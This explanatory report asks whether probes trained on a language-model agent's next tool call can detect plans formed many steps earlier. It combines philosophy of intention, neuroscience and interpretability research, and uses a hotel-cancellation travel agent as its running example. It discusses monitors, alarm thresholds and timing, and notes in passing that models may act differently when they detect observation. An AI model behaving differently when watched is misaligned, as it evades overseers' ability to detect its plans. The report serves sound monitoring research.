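# Can decoders trained on an AI agent's next action detect its longer-term plans?

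## The question, the agent and the decoder

A decoder is a trained function that predicts an action from signals recorded inside the system that will perform it. Neuroscientists train decoders on brain activity, and AI researchers train them on the internal numbers of agents, which are language models or other networks that act in an environment over many steps. Most decoders for agents are trained to predict the next action, such as which tool the agent is about to call. But many worries about agents concern plans that an agent adopts early and carries out much later. It is far from obvious that a decoder trained on the next action can detect such a plan.

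A proximal intention is an intention to do something now or to continue doing it. A distal intention is an intention to do something later, held until the time or occasion comes. Philosophers disagree about what else an intention requires, but these definitions are enough to set up the problem. In this report, a plan is a distal intention to perform several ordered or conditional acts.

Suppose a user with a refundable hotel booking in Lisbon asks a language model with access to booking sites to arrange the rest of the trip and keep the cost down. At step 2, the model forms a plan to cancel the hotel at step 12, once it has found a cheaper one. The intention to cancel is distal from step 2 to step 11 and becomes proximal at step 12. Between steps 2 and 12, the model looks up flights, checks museum hours and compares room prices. A model without the plan could make the same calls in the same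 order. A perfect decoder of the next action, applied at step 3, would therefore correctly predict "flight search" in both cases.

### How a language model agent runs

An agent of this kind is a language model inside a software loop called a harness or scaffold. The loop starts from a prompt containing the user's request, the developer's instructions and a list of tools. The model writes some reasoning text and then a tool call, a short structured piece of text that names a tool and its inputs (a hotel search with two dates, for instance). The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the transcript. The model then receives the whole transcript, and the next step begins. At each step, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), the model either answers directly or calls a tool and continues from the result. The horizon of a prediction is the number of steps between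 the decoder's reading and the predicted action. At step 2, the cancellation has a horizon of ten steps.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that a model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that mix in information from earlier text. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both sports and animals, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. The model uses the last vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a tool call thirty tokens long takes thirty rounds.

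Activations are the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the activations that matter most here are those in the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. This vector typically has thousands of entries. Training does not require a model to reserve one of them for "will cancel the hotel", so if a plan is present at all, researchers have to find it statistically.

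### How long agents work unattended

Twelve steps is a short run by current standards. *AgencyBench* (Liu, 2026) contains 138 tasks in 32 scenarios drawn from everyday uses of AI, and a scenario takes on average 90 tool calls, a million tokens and hours of running time. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes a night in November when coding agents, managed by another AI session, built 11 features of a phone app one after another over 14.6 hours. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger run at the AI company Anthropic, where 1,000 agents reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours without steering from a researcher. An earlier version of that project lasted 11 days with a researcher directing it.

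Steps are a better unit for a decoder than clock time, which only roughly indicates how much an agent has done. In Blahunka's log, the model was working for only 26% of the night, and most of the rest went to tool calls such as builds and tests.

Some widely quoted figures on AI agents measure tasks by how long they would take a human, not by how long an agent works unattended. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the "time horizon" is the length of task, in hours of expert human work, at which an agent is likely to succeed half the time. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, says this is not how long agents can act on their own. Figures from the AI company OpenAI also use human hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research assignments of two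 to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For assignments of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. People could therefore leave agents alone with larger jobs in October than in March, but these figures don't measure how many steps a plan has to last.

### Training a linear probe

A probe is a decoder, usually small, that reads a network's activations. The simplest common version is linear. For example, a researcher might use a probe to predict, at any step of the travel program, whether the next action is a cancellation.

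The researcher runs the program on several hundred trips and saves the residual stream vector, h, from one layer at the last token before each act. The log supplies the labels: y = 1 if the program then cancelled something, y = 0 if it did anything else. The next job is to find a list of weights w, one for each entry of h, and a single number b, so that

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

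comes out close to 1 before cancellations and close to 0 before everything else. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, which measures how far h extends along the direction w. The function σ squeezes that total into a probability: a total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, a total of −2 gives 0.12. Fitting means adjusting w and b to make the sum of −log p over the positive cases and −log(1 − p) over the negative ones as small as possible. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, because a vector with thousands of entries can fit a few hundred examples perfectly by accident.

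The test then uses held-out episodes, meaning whole trips that played no part in the fitting. Splitting by step instead would be a mistake, because steps 6 and 7 of one trip share nearly all their text, and a probe fitted on one could do well on the other just from features that identify the trip.

Tatsat and Shater applied a refined version of this recipe to two openly available models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens before each action and passed the average through sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, which people can inspect more easily. One probe predicts whether the step requires a tool, and another predicts whether the coming call carries low, medium or high risk. The input ended at the moment of decision, so nothing the model wrote at that step or afterwards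 could leak into the prediction. On held-out steps, the tool probe was right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. Probes on the raw activations were more accurate, but Tatsat and Shater kept the sparse version because an auditor can look up which features produced a warning.

### What a score is worth

Accuracy can overstate how well a probe works when most cases belong to one class. The risk probe for GPT-OSS classified 90.3% of tool calls correctly, but 876 of the 987 calls in the test were low-risk, so always answering "low" would have scored 88.8%. The probe correctly labelled 49 of the 69 high-risk calls.

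For this reason researchers often report AUROC, the chance that a decoder scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, if a decoder gives scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three trips that end in a cancellation, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two trips that don't, there are six pairs with one trip of each kind. The trip that ends in a cancellation has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, whatever the proportion of positives.

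A monitor is a decoder, or a reader of text, that raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. AUROC does not determine where to set that threshold, and the choice matters more the longer an agent runs. If a monitor wrongly fires on 1% of harmless steps and the errors are independent, a run of 90 harmless steps has about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm.

A good score also needs a baseline. A random-label control provides one by measuring how well a probe can score by memorising. The researcher gives each destination city an arbitrary label, keeps it fixed across all trips, and trains the same kind of probe on those labels. If the probe reaches 0.80 on these arbitrary labels, then 0.85 on real cancellations is weak evidence that the activations contain information about cancelling itself.

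The text-only baseline is a classifier that receives the transcript up to the same point but not the activations. A user who writes "money is very tight" makes a cancellation at step 12 more likely, whether or not the program has formed a plan at step 2. If a classifier can get the same score from the user's message, the probe may be detecting circumstances that make a plan likely rather than the plan itself. Tatsat and Shater's feature labels give some reason to take this possibility seriously. For Gemma, the features that counted most towards the risk score concern passwords, logins and accounts, which a reader could also notice in the transcript.

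Even if a probe beats both comparisons, the model may not use the information the probe reads. The tool probe's labels record whether the task required a tool. When the researchers replayed held-out episodes, GPT-OSS failed to make the call on 34.2% of the steps that required one. The probe had flagged the need for a tool in about three quarters of those failures, so evidence of the need was present in the activations. The researchers also removed the probe's top ten features, which changed 4 of 10 predictions for GPT-OSS. But they removed them only from the probe's input, which they note reveals what the monitor relies on. Testing what the model relies on requires changing the activations while it is generating and seeing whether it acts differently.

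### Three meanings of "generalise"

When people say that a next-action decoder "generalises", they often mean that it works on new tasks. Tatsat and Shater tested this by applying their tool probe, without refitting, to a different benchmark of function calls. The probe agreed with the correct label on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma, but it was still predicting the next action. For plans, "generalises" can mean three other things.

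Time transfer means taking a decoder trained on the moments just before an act and applying it unchanged at an earlier step to predict the same act. The researcher fits w and b on the moments just before cancellations, freezes them, and computes the score at step 2. Time transfer has succeeded if the score is higher in trips where the agent goes on to cancel at step 12.

Plan transfer means using a decoder trained on single acts, without retraining it, to distinguish between plans of several acts. For example, "find a cheaper room, book it, then cancel the old one" and "cancel the old one, then look for a room" contain much the same acts in a different order. A frozen cancellation probe might score high at step 2 under both plans, and so pass the test of time transfer, but fail to distinguish between them. The difference matters to the traveller, who may end up with nowhere to sleep if the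 old room is cancelled first.

Retraining means fitting a new decoder of the same kind on labels that describe later actions or whole plans. Here the researcher takes the vectors saved at step 2, labels each by what happened at step 12, and finds a new w and b.

Success at retraining does not show success at time transfer or plan transfer. The new weights may pick out a direction in the activations that the old weights ignore, in which case the plan is readable at step 2 and the next-action decoder is blind to it. The inference does work in the other direction, at least for time transfer. The frozen probe is itself one of the linear functions that retraining searches through, so if retraining with plenty of data finds nothing at step 2, the frozen probe won't find anything there either. (With little data, a retrained probe can overfit and lose to a frozen one.)

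Next actions are easy to label because the log records what the agent did. Plans take much more work to label, and the labels are often wrong. The travel program plans at step 2 to cancel if a cheaper room turns up. In some trips none does, so a researcher who labels by outcome marks those trips "no plan" even though the program had one. The same method wrongly labels other trips as containing the plan at step 2, when the program only came up with the cancellation at step 11. Decoders for harmful plans are even harder to train because there may be very few known examples. If next-action decoders could detect plans without being changed, researchers would avoid much of this trouble.

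### Why the timing of an alarm matters

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track, among other things, how well companies can oversee and intervene in what their agents do. How much an intervention can achieve depends on when the alarm comes. In the run Martin describes, a classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it took effect. If a single action does all the damage, a check just before it may be enough, provided the check is accurate and somebody is ready to respond.

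Plans are harder to stop without side effects. A monitor that fires only at step 12 can block the cancellation, but by then the program has probably booked the cheaper room, so the traveller is left paying for two. An alarm at step 3 would give a person nine steps to read the transcript and check what the program is planning. Some early alarms would be unnecessary, because the program may never find a cheaper room and would then keep the old booking anyway.

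## How philosophers separate intending to act now from intending to act later

An alarm at step 3 is possible only if something in the agent already amounts to having the plan at that step. Philosophers have debated the same question about people for decades. In 1963 Donald Davidson explained intentions without treating them as states of mind. He held that saying someone acted "with the intention of" saving money only redescribes the act in terms of what the person wanted and believed. This account leaves out people who intend something but haven't done anything about it yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to review a book but hasn't opened it. Davidson changed his mind in 1978, and most philosophers since then have treated intending as a state that can exist well before the act.

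Several of them divided this state into two kinds. John Searle (1983) distinguished prior intentions from intentions in action, and Myles Brand (1984) distinguished prospective from immediate intentions. Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) distinguished future-directed from present-directed intentions, and Bratman (1987) built a general theory of planning on the future-directed kind. Alfred Mele's *Springs of Action* (1992) distinguished distal from proximal intentions. In *On snubbing proximal intentions* (2018), Mele defended the proximal kind against philosophers who think it plays a much smaller role than others assume.

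### Where the terms do not match

These four accounts disagree about when the earlier intention ends, though some philosophers have treated their terms as equivalent. Bratman equated Searle's terms with his own in a footnote, and Keestra (2014) notes in *Sculpting the space of actions* that Mele put the differences down to varying terminology. In *Against the Distinction Between Intentions*, Brozzo (2021) counts Searle (1983) and Mele (1992) among those who hold that the earlier intention lasts only until just before the act. Brian O'Shaughnessy objected with the case of a swimmer who decides on Monday to cross the English Channel on Tuesday. He argued that if Monday's intention vanished at the first stroke, nothing would keep the swimmer going. Searle accepted in 1991 that the earlier intention persists.

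Searle and Mele also disagree about what an intention to act now contains. For Searle, an intention in action to raise one's arm includes how the arm goes up and how fast. For Mele, a proximal intention inherits the content of the distal one and can be very sketchy. His example is Wilma, who sees a baby leaning out of a fourth-storey window and starts running before she has worked out how to save him.

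Searle's and Mele's distinctions also classify intentions differently just before an act, which is when a next-action decoder reads activations. Searle distinguishes prior intentions, which precede an act, from intentions in action, which are at work in the act itself. He needed the second kind because people do some things on purpose without deciding beforehand, such as waving an arm. Mele calls an intention proximal if it is to act now, and separates it from an intention to act later. Suppose the travel program has settled on cancelling the hotel right away but has not yet written the call. Its intention is proximal in Mele's sense but seems to be a prior intention in Searle's. Mele's terms therefore fit a next-action decoder better.

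None of these lines is sharp. Bratman points out that even an intention to start a car now concerns something that extends a little way into the future. Waller (2021), in *Weighing in on decisions in the brain*, calls an intention proximal if the act is due within roughly the next few seconds or minutes. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose books include *Intention*, denied that there is a sharp difference between "I am doing A" and "I am going to do A" when people give them as reasons for what they are doing.

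### What an intention for later does

Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, says that plans settle practical questions, raise the problem of how to carry them out, filter the possible solutions and guide action. Plans can do this only if they are fairly stable, so they must also resist reconsideration.

To settle a question is to stop deliberating about it. People sometimes settle on one of several options that look equally attractive given everything they want and believe. For example, the travel program might find two rooms at the same price, equally close to the centre, and pick one to book later. Its preferences may be the same whichever room it picks. If so, a decoder that responds only to preferences would do no better than chance at identifying the room, even though the program has already chosen it.

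Settling a question would achieve little if people reconsidered it at every step. New information can still override the resistance to reconsideration, as when someone who has resolved to vote yes at a meeting hears that the building is on fire (Brozzo's example). *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2026) describes a case in which the resistance helps people follow through. Someone has to do something burdensome before Friday and could put it off each day from Monday to Thursday. People can decide to do it early in the week and then do so, despite the temptation to wait.

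*Beyond Deliberation* (2026) describes someone who settles on a career, never reconsiders and learns nothing decisive, but when the plan next comes up months later, it no longer motivates her. If commitment to a plan can fade like this, a decoder that responds to the plan's content may keep responding after the commitment is gone.

Forming an intention also leaves an agent with details to work out. Once the program has decided to cancel the old booking when a cheaper room turns up, it has to find out which rooms are free and how long the booking is refundable. Bratman calls such plans partial because they leave many details open at first. The plan at step 2 may therefore contain very little about the tool call at step 12 beyond its purpose.

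The filtering role comes from a demand for consistency. Bratman can rationally want to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing he can't do both, but he can't rationally intend both. A person's intentions should all fit into one plan that could succeed if the person's beliefs are true. An AI agent that intends to cancel the old hotel therefore has a reason to rule out a prepaid airport transfer to it. So some of the evidence for a plan between steps 2 and 12 may be in the options the agent never takes up.

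Bratman uses the same demand to argue that people can do something intentionally without intending to do exactly that. In his example, someone plays two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. The player knows the games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, but reasonably tries for both to raise the chance of hitting one. The player hits target 1 through skill, and so hits it intentionally. If that required an intention to hit target 1, the player must also have intended to hit target 2, having tried for it in the same way. But knowingly intending two things that can't both happen is irrational, and the player was not being irrational. A log of an agent's successful acts is therefore an imperfect source of training labels for its intentions, even if the agent did everything in it on purpose.

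Proximal intentions need much less of this. They settle the agent on an act, but often there was no open question to settle. In an example from Mele that Waller cites, people open their own office doors intentionally without first deciding to. If the act starts within a second, the agent also has little time to reconsider. Whether the other roles matter depends on how long the act lasts. In Waller's example, someone who intends to meet a friend for a drink now goes on to find the house keys and rules out locking up for the night. A Channel swimmer can tire early and reconsider which stroke to use. Writing a single tool call is a much smaller act. If the states before such calls are intentions at all, they are minimal proximal intentions, which only have to start the right act and sustain it until it is done.

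### Pacherie's cascade

Between 2006 and 2008, Elisabeth Pacherie developed a model with three levels of intention instead of two. Mylopoulos and Pacherie restated and revised it in *Intentions* (2019). *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (Bridewell, 2022) illustrates the levels with someone who means to grab a pen from a desk. The distal intention is to grab a pen, the proximal intention picks out a particular pen, and the motor intention selects a movement for grabbing it.

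| Level | What it represents | What it hands down | What it monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distal | The goal and the plan, mostly as a description | An action plan | Whether the act still fits the agent's reasons, including any side effects |
| Proximal | This act, in the situation as the agent now perceives it | A definite act on a definite object | Progress towards the immediate goal |
| Motor | A movement aimed at a goal, in a format the motor system can use | Commands for the movement | Precision and smoothness, automatically and at a very fine time scale |

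Distal intentions play most of the roles Bratman describes. Mylopoulos and Pacherie argue that their contents must consist of concepts, because the agent has to check them for consistency with beliefs and other intentions. At the proximal level, the agent combines the plan with perception and memory of what movements are available. Deciding to start now is only one part of fitting the plan to the situation. Motor intentions also reflect a purpose, since people grasp a cup differently depending on whether they are about to drink from it or turn it upside down.

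In Bratman's account, a present-directed intention replaces the future-directed one when the time to act comes. In Pacherie's, the distal intention remains active during the action, and it is at this level that the person notices if an unexpected side effect defeats the point of the act. Problems at a lower level can also lead to changes at a higher one. For example, someone who fails to grab a pen may try another movement, reach for a different pen or change the plan.

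In the 2019 revision, Mylopoulos and Pacherie argue that a higher intention only biases the content of the lower one, probably by directing attention, and does not fix it. An intention to pick up a cup, for example, leaves open the grip, force and angle, which depend on the cup's size, shape and position.

Distal and proximal intentions are also conceptual while motor intentions are not, which makes it hard to explain how they connect. Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia proposed that a proximal intention can simply point to a motor representation, much as a person can say "follow that route" while pointing to a line on a map. Mylopoulos and Pacherie reply that the speaker must already know which line to point to. Their solution relies on motor schemas, which are stored outlines of familiar actions with some values left open, such as the distance from hand to target. People activate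 a schema through concepts they acquired by performing the action. A figure skating fan who has never skated may know what a triple salchow is without having a concept that could initiate the jump.

If this model is right, the change of format comes below the proximal level, so a decoder trained on proximal intentions would have a better chance of responding to distal ones than a decoder trained on motor signals would. Biasing gives less reason to expect this, because a plan that leaves many acts open does not determine which proximal intention will follow, and the act does not reveal the plan, as with the flight search at step 3.

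### Time, detail and purpose

Triberti and Riva (2016), in *Being Present in Action*, explain the cascade with someone who wants to become a psychologist and therefore decides to write a psychology essay now. Becoming a psychologist is further in the future than writing the essay and more abstract, and the essay is a means to it. Because these three differences occur together in the example, readers can easily mistake them for a single difference.

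An intention to act later can be more detailed than an intention to act now. At step 2, the travel program may have a distal but very detailed intention to cancel one particular booking, identified by its reference number, at step 12. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studied plans of this sort in people and called them implementation intentions. They tie an act to a cue, as when a dieter resolves to skip dessert when ordering dinner at a restaurant, and they make people more likely to reach their goals. The program may also start looking for something cheaper at step 2 with no idea where to look, which is a proximal intention with hardly any detail. Brozzo makes the same point with a shopper who leaves the house before deciding on a route or a shop.

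Some social psychologists use the term "distal intent" to distinguish ends from means. For Plaks and Robinson (2015), in *Construal level and free will beliefs shape perceptions*, proximal intent is awareness and control of the act itself, and distal intent is having the larger aim in mind while performing it. In one of their experiments, 149 students read about Alex, who wants to kill Linda and plans to drown her. The versions differed in whether Alex was thinking of killing her at the moment of her death, and in whether he controlled the fatal act. On a scale from 0 to 6, the students judged him most harshly when both were true (5.69), less harshly when he had only the aim in mind (5.07) or only control of the act (4.34), and least harshly when neither was true (3.67). People evidently treat the two as separable, but both belong to the moment of the act, and Plaks and Robinson explicitly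 distinguish distal intent from a plan made beforehand.

The psychologists' definition gives nearly opposite answers from Mele's in the hotel example. At step 12 the program sends the cancellation to keep the cost down. For the psychologists, keeping the cost down is the distal intent, even though the program is pursuing it right then. At step 2 the intention to cancel is distal for Mele, but not for the psychologists, because cancelling is only a means.

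The confusion could easily spoil an experiment on decoders. Suppose a decoder trained on tool calls fails to detect intentions to act later, and all the later intentions in the test are vague, such as making the trip cheaper. The decoder might have failed because of the vagueness rather than the timing. A fairer test would keep the act and its details fixed and change only the timing, for example by asking the program to cancel a given booking either immediately or after it has checked the museum hours.

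### One intention or two

Does the intention that the program forms at step 2 become its intention at step 12, or does a new one have to replace it? Davidson thought that an intention "of exactly the same kind" is present before and during the act. Brozzo defends a version of this view. Someone who now intends to raise an arm in ten minutes will, ten minutes later, intend to raise it now. The intention is the same one, and it can now start the movement because the person realises that the time has come. Beliefs and desires work the same way. A belief that one has an appointment at 3 p.m. and a desire to keep it get a person moving at the right time, and nobody thinks that a special "executive desire" has to appear then.

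As Brozzo reads him, Mele thinks that a distal intention, to act later, and a proximal intention, to act now, are two separate intentions. The proximal intention takes its content from the distal one, triggers the brain activity that produces the movement, and sustains the movement until it is finished. Mele did consider that a distal intention might evolve into a proximal one, but Brozzo notes that this is compatible with there being two intentions.

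Brozzo argues mainly from economy. A person who keeps track of time doesn't need a second intention, but may still form one. A defender of two intentions can reply that realising the time has come produces a new proximal intention. People also sometimes notice that it is 3 p.m., still intend to go, and stay on the sofa. Acting therefore takes something more than the old intention and knowing the time, although that may not be another intention.

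A new proximal intention may not start every act, which is a problem for the two-intention view. *On why proximal intentions need to remain snubbed*, a reply to Mele, argues that other states can trigger at least some intentional actions. Ellen Fridland gives the example of elite sprinters, who all intend to go at the starter's gun but differ in how well they start, which suggests that something other than the intention triggers the start. Waller answers that hearing the gun may activate the intention the sprinter already has, because the gun is part of its content, and that this intention then works with trained mechanisms. Either way, a conditional plan could lead to action without a new intention. Researchers who assume that a proximal intention precedes every act would then mislabel some of their examples.

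It would be convenient if the one-intention view predicted that time transfer succeeds and the two-intention view predicted that it fails. Neither prediction follows.

Suppose there is one lasting intention to cancel, whose content is the same at steps 2 and 12 but whose force changes. A decoder that responds to the content will score high at step 2, while one that responds to the change in force will score low until step 12. The choice of negative examples determines which decoder a researcher gets. Researchers usually label a step 0 unless a cancellation immediately follows it. Steps 2 to 11 of a trip with the plan then count as negatives, even though the intention is present throughout. On this view, training with these labels makes the decoder disregard the plan, because it pushes the weights away from the lasting content and towards whatever is new at step 12. Leaving those steps out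 of the training data would remove this pressure, but the decoder might not distinguish a cancellation due now from one due in ten steps.

If a new intention appears at step 12 and its content has a form of its own, a decoder trained on it will detect nothing at step 2. But two intentions can encode the same content in the same way, and then the decoder could respond to both. If the earlier intention also persists into the act, as O'Shaughnessy argued, then activations saved at step 12 reflect both intentions, and the decoder may have learned from the older one. Transfer is harder on Pacherie's account, because her proximal intention includes details of the current situation that don't exist at step 2. For the travel program, one such detail might be the price of the new room it has just found.

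Transfer can also fail even if all intentions are of one kind. In Brozzo's own theory, a person has many intentions at different levels of detail, and one ranks above another if the person carries out the first by carrying out the second. For example, someone at a party intends to have a drink, then to drink champagne, then to take a glass from a passing tray. New and more specific intentions can form at any time. If the program intends at step 2 only to keep the trip cheap, and settles on cancelling at step 11, there is no intention to cancel for a decoder to detect at step 2. The number of intentions matters less for a decoder than whether the content of the later act is already present at the earlier step and in the same form.

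Some researchers explain extended agency without distal intentions. *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* attributes to Sripada (2025) the view that extended agency is a series of decisions about what to do now. On this view, an agent sticks with a long project because the rewards and its map of its options stay stable. The program at step 2 would have no intention to cancel, only a lasting preference for cheap trips that will make cancelling attractive later. A decoder could predict the cancellation from that preference even though there would be no plan to detect.

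The same work uses the Friday case against this view. It considers three explanations for why people do the costly task early that don't involve a stored intention: the task was not costly compared with the alternatives, the growing risk of delay made acting early the better choice, or people had simulated the early action and stored the steps as a unit. It rejects all three, arguing that memory for facts and past events cannot preserve a commitment. The growing-risk explanation looks the hardest to dismiss, because an agent that only weighs its next move would also act early if the risk rose fast enough. Cases in which delay carries no extra risk and people still stick to the day they chose would be better evidence of a stored intention.

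For an agent, the two equally good rooms offer a cleaner test. If the agent decides only when it books, its activations at step 2 should not predict which room it will choose, except through habits such as taking the first one listed. Researchers could control for such habits by shuffling the list.

### Waller's test for an intention in the brain

Waller lists six functions that a brain signal would have to perform to count as an intention. Three concern planning. The signal should indicate that the agent is settled on one option, represent the plan, and be connected to the agent as a person rather than just to some subsystem. The other three concern the act, which the signal should help initiate, guide and sustain.

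She applies the list to activity in the supplementary and pre-supplementary motor areas. Activity there builds up slowly before people make self-initiated movements. This build-up, called the readiness potential, begins before they report being aware of an intention to move. Some neuroscientists have described it as an intention. Others, including Mele in *Effective Intentions* (2009), have argued that it may only be preparation for a movement or a bias towards it.

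Waller defends the first function by arguing that being committed to an act involves ruling out incompatible ones. Damage to these areas weakens people's ability to hold back actions. One patient with damage on both sides kept grabbing and using nearby objects at the wrong moments. As for representing a plan, damage to the supplementary motor area impairs sequences of movements, but the readiness potential also appears before mental arithmetic, so it may not represent movements in particular. The link to the person is also uncertain, because studies disagree on whether the timing of the readiness potential tracks the moment of awareness, and the potential looked much the same in hypnotised people who squeezed a ball without being aware of intending to.

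Waller concludes that activity in the supplementary motor areas partly fits the planning functions of an intention, but that the case for it serving an intention's functions in action is weak. Patients with damage that includes the supplementary motor area may stop initiating even everyday behaviour such as speaking or eating, which suggests that the area has a role in starting acts. But in monkeys, activity there is not sufficient to start an action. Waller finds the primary motor cortex and, to a lesser degree, the premotor cortex better candidates for guiding and sustaining a movement.

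Her argument from inhibition is open to doubt, because an area that suppressed unwanted responses in general would pass this test without representing any plan. Still, her result is surprising, because the activity fits the planning functions better even though it comes within a second or two of the movement, when one would expect a proximal intention to be starting and steering the act. A decoder trained on this activity could predict movements accurately without showing that the person was already settled on making them.

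## What could count as a distal intention in an AI agent, and where it would be stored

Waller compared brain activity with a list of what intentions do. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, makes the same kind of comparison for language models in *Intention-like representations in language models?* and explains it in *#26 Iwan Williams*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. A decoder can detect distal intentions only if the model has them, and Williams asks whether anything researchers have found inside language models would qualify.

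### Williams's five tests

Williams begins with directive function. A belief that the hotel booking is cancelled should change if the booking is still active, whereas an intention to cancel it should make the program send the cancellation. Williams then asks how far ahead a state can reach (distality) and how many details it can leave open (abstraction). The tests of commitment and planning come largely from Bratman. A state should settle a choice and keep it settled, lead the agent to work out how to carry it out, and rule out conflicting plans.

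Williams uses two candidates in the tests, function vectors and output features. A function vector represents a task. For example, if a prompt lists pairs of opposites and ends with "up", a model answers "down". Eric Todd and colleagues found a vector inside the model that helps produce such answers. When they inserted it while the model was processing "common", with no examples in the prompt, the model answered "rare". An output feature promotes a particular word. Researchers at Anthropic gave their model Claude the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and found a feature for "rabbit" active before the second line began. This feature influenced both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

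Both candidates steer what the model writes, so both have something like a directive function. But the same vector can also be active while the model is reading a prompt and writing nothing, in which case it may only describe what the model is reading. This matters a lot for agents because tool results can make up much of the transcript. If a "cancel" feature is active while the travel program reads a hotel's cancellation policy, the feature may not indicate a plan to cancel.

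The evidence for distality and abstraction is fairly good, but only over short distances. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report that Williams's evidence covers content at least ten tokens ahead. A single tool call can take thirty tokens, so a state that lasts for ten may not last through one action. The plan to cancel the hotel has to last ten steps, with pages of search results in between.

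Output features, at least, also meet the planning condition fairly well. A feature for rhyming with "it" activates features for several suitable words, much as having a goal leads an agent to consider ways of achieving it.

Commitment is the requirement for an intention that the model meets least well. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the same time, and both influence the line. The software then draws a word at random from the model's probabilities, so the result might be "rabbit" in seven runs out of ten and another word in the rest. Williams concludes that these features bias the outcome without settling it.

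Friedman and Duede object that people often carry out plan A in a way that leaves plan B open, so the influence of a rejected option doesn't show that someone is uncommitted. This is a fair point about influence, but it doesn't address the random draw. A traveller with a second choice of room uses it when the first falls through, not at random three times in ten. Researchers could check whether the travel program has a fallback or is undecided by running it many times from the same transcript. If it changes rooms only when the first one sells out, the second was a fallback, whereas if it changes rooms when nothing else has changed, it had not yet settled on a room.

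Sampling may also settle the choice. Once the software has sampled the words "I'll take the room in Alfama", they are in the transcript and every later step takes them as input. The program could then behave as if it were committed, even though its activations at step 2 only leaned towards one option.

Williams and five co-authors are more optimistic in *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, they distinguish three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought artists need, and argue that all three may arise in at least some generative models.

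### Telling a plan from a thought about cancelling

If a probe detects the concept of cancellation at step 3, the program might intend to cancel, but it might also have registered that the booking allows cancellation, be working out what cancelling would cost, or have read an instruction not to cancel. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) therefore argues that researchers need to decode propositional attitudes, such as belief, desire or intention towards a whole proposition. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to identify the attitude as well as the proposition, because a system can represent a war as something to bring about or as something that has happened.

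Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. A log for a chess program might record that its goal is to win, that it is 80% confident of winning if it moves its queen to f8, and that it now has the goal of making that move. A log for the travel program at step 3 should include the goal of cancelling the hotel if a cheaper room becomes available.

It is not obvious how a probe could produce that entry, because researchers need to know the right answers to train one. In the board game Othello, the list of moves determines the position, so researchers can check a probe's reading of every square, but they have no such record of a system's goals. Interventions can at least show whether a model uses the information a probe reads. When researchers altered a model's activations so that the probe read a black piece as white, the model chose moves that suited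 the altered board. The equivalent test for a plan would be to alter the activations at step 3 and see whether the program still cancels at step 12.

Whether any of this amounts to having intentions is a further question. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models have internal representations of the world, meaning states that carry information about it, affect what the model does and were selected by training. They cite, among other evidence, probes on the Othello model that identified the contents of squares with an error rate of only 1.7%. But beliefs, desires and intentions also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for these suggestive but inconclusive. Coding agents often write a bullet-point plan and then follow it through many steps of writing and testing. However, users set the agents' goals, each session starts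 afresh, and training may have given the agents a collection of habits that depend on the prompt.

The first two doubts matter little in the hotel example. A person who cancels a booking because an employer asked still intends to cancel it, and the plan only has to last until step 12 of one session. The patchwork is more of a problem, because if a small change in wording at step 5 could make the program stop trying to save money, it is hard to say that it was planning anything.

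Friedman and Duede argue that internal evidence can't answer such questions unless researchers also study behaviour in varied situations. They cite neuroscience research on weakly electric fish, which adjust their electric fields when they meet. Researchers mapped this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They learned that prey produce much narrower signals only by watching the fish hunt. When they applied these narrower signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

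In the hotel case, researchers would have to change the situation instead of watching ordinary runs. For instance, they could offer a cheap prepaid transfer to the old hotel at step 5 and see whether the program declines it. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models may act differently when they detect that they are being observed, which is one reason to keep looking at activations as well.

### A formal definition of acting with an intention

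*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention using structural causal influence models, without mentioning activations. These models are graphs that connect an agent's decision to the events it affects and to the agent's utility, a number for how good the result is for the agent. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an act if some other act would have been just as good, had that other act been guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

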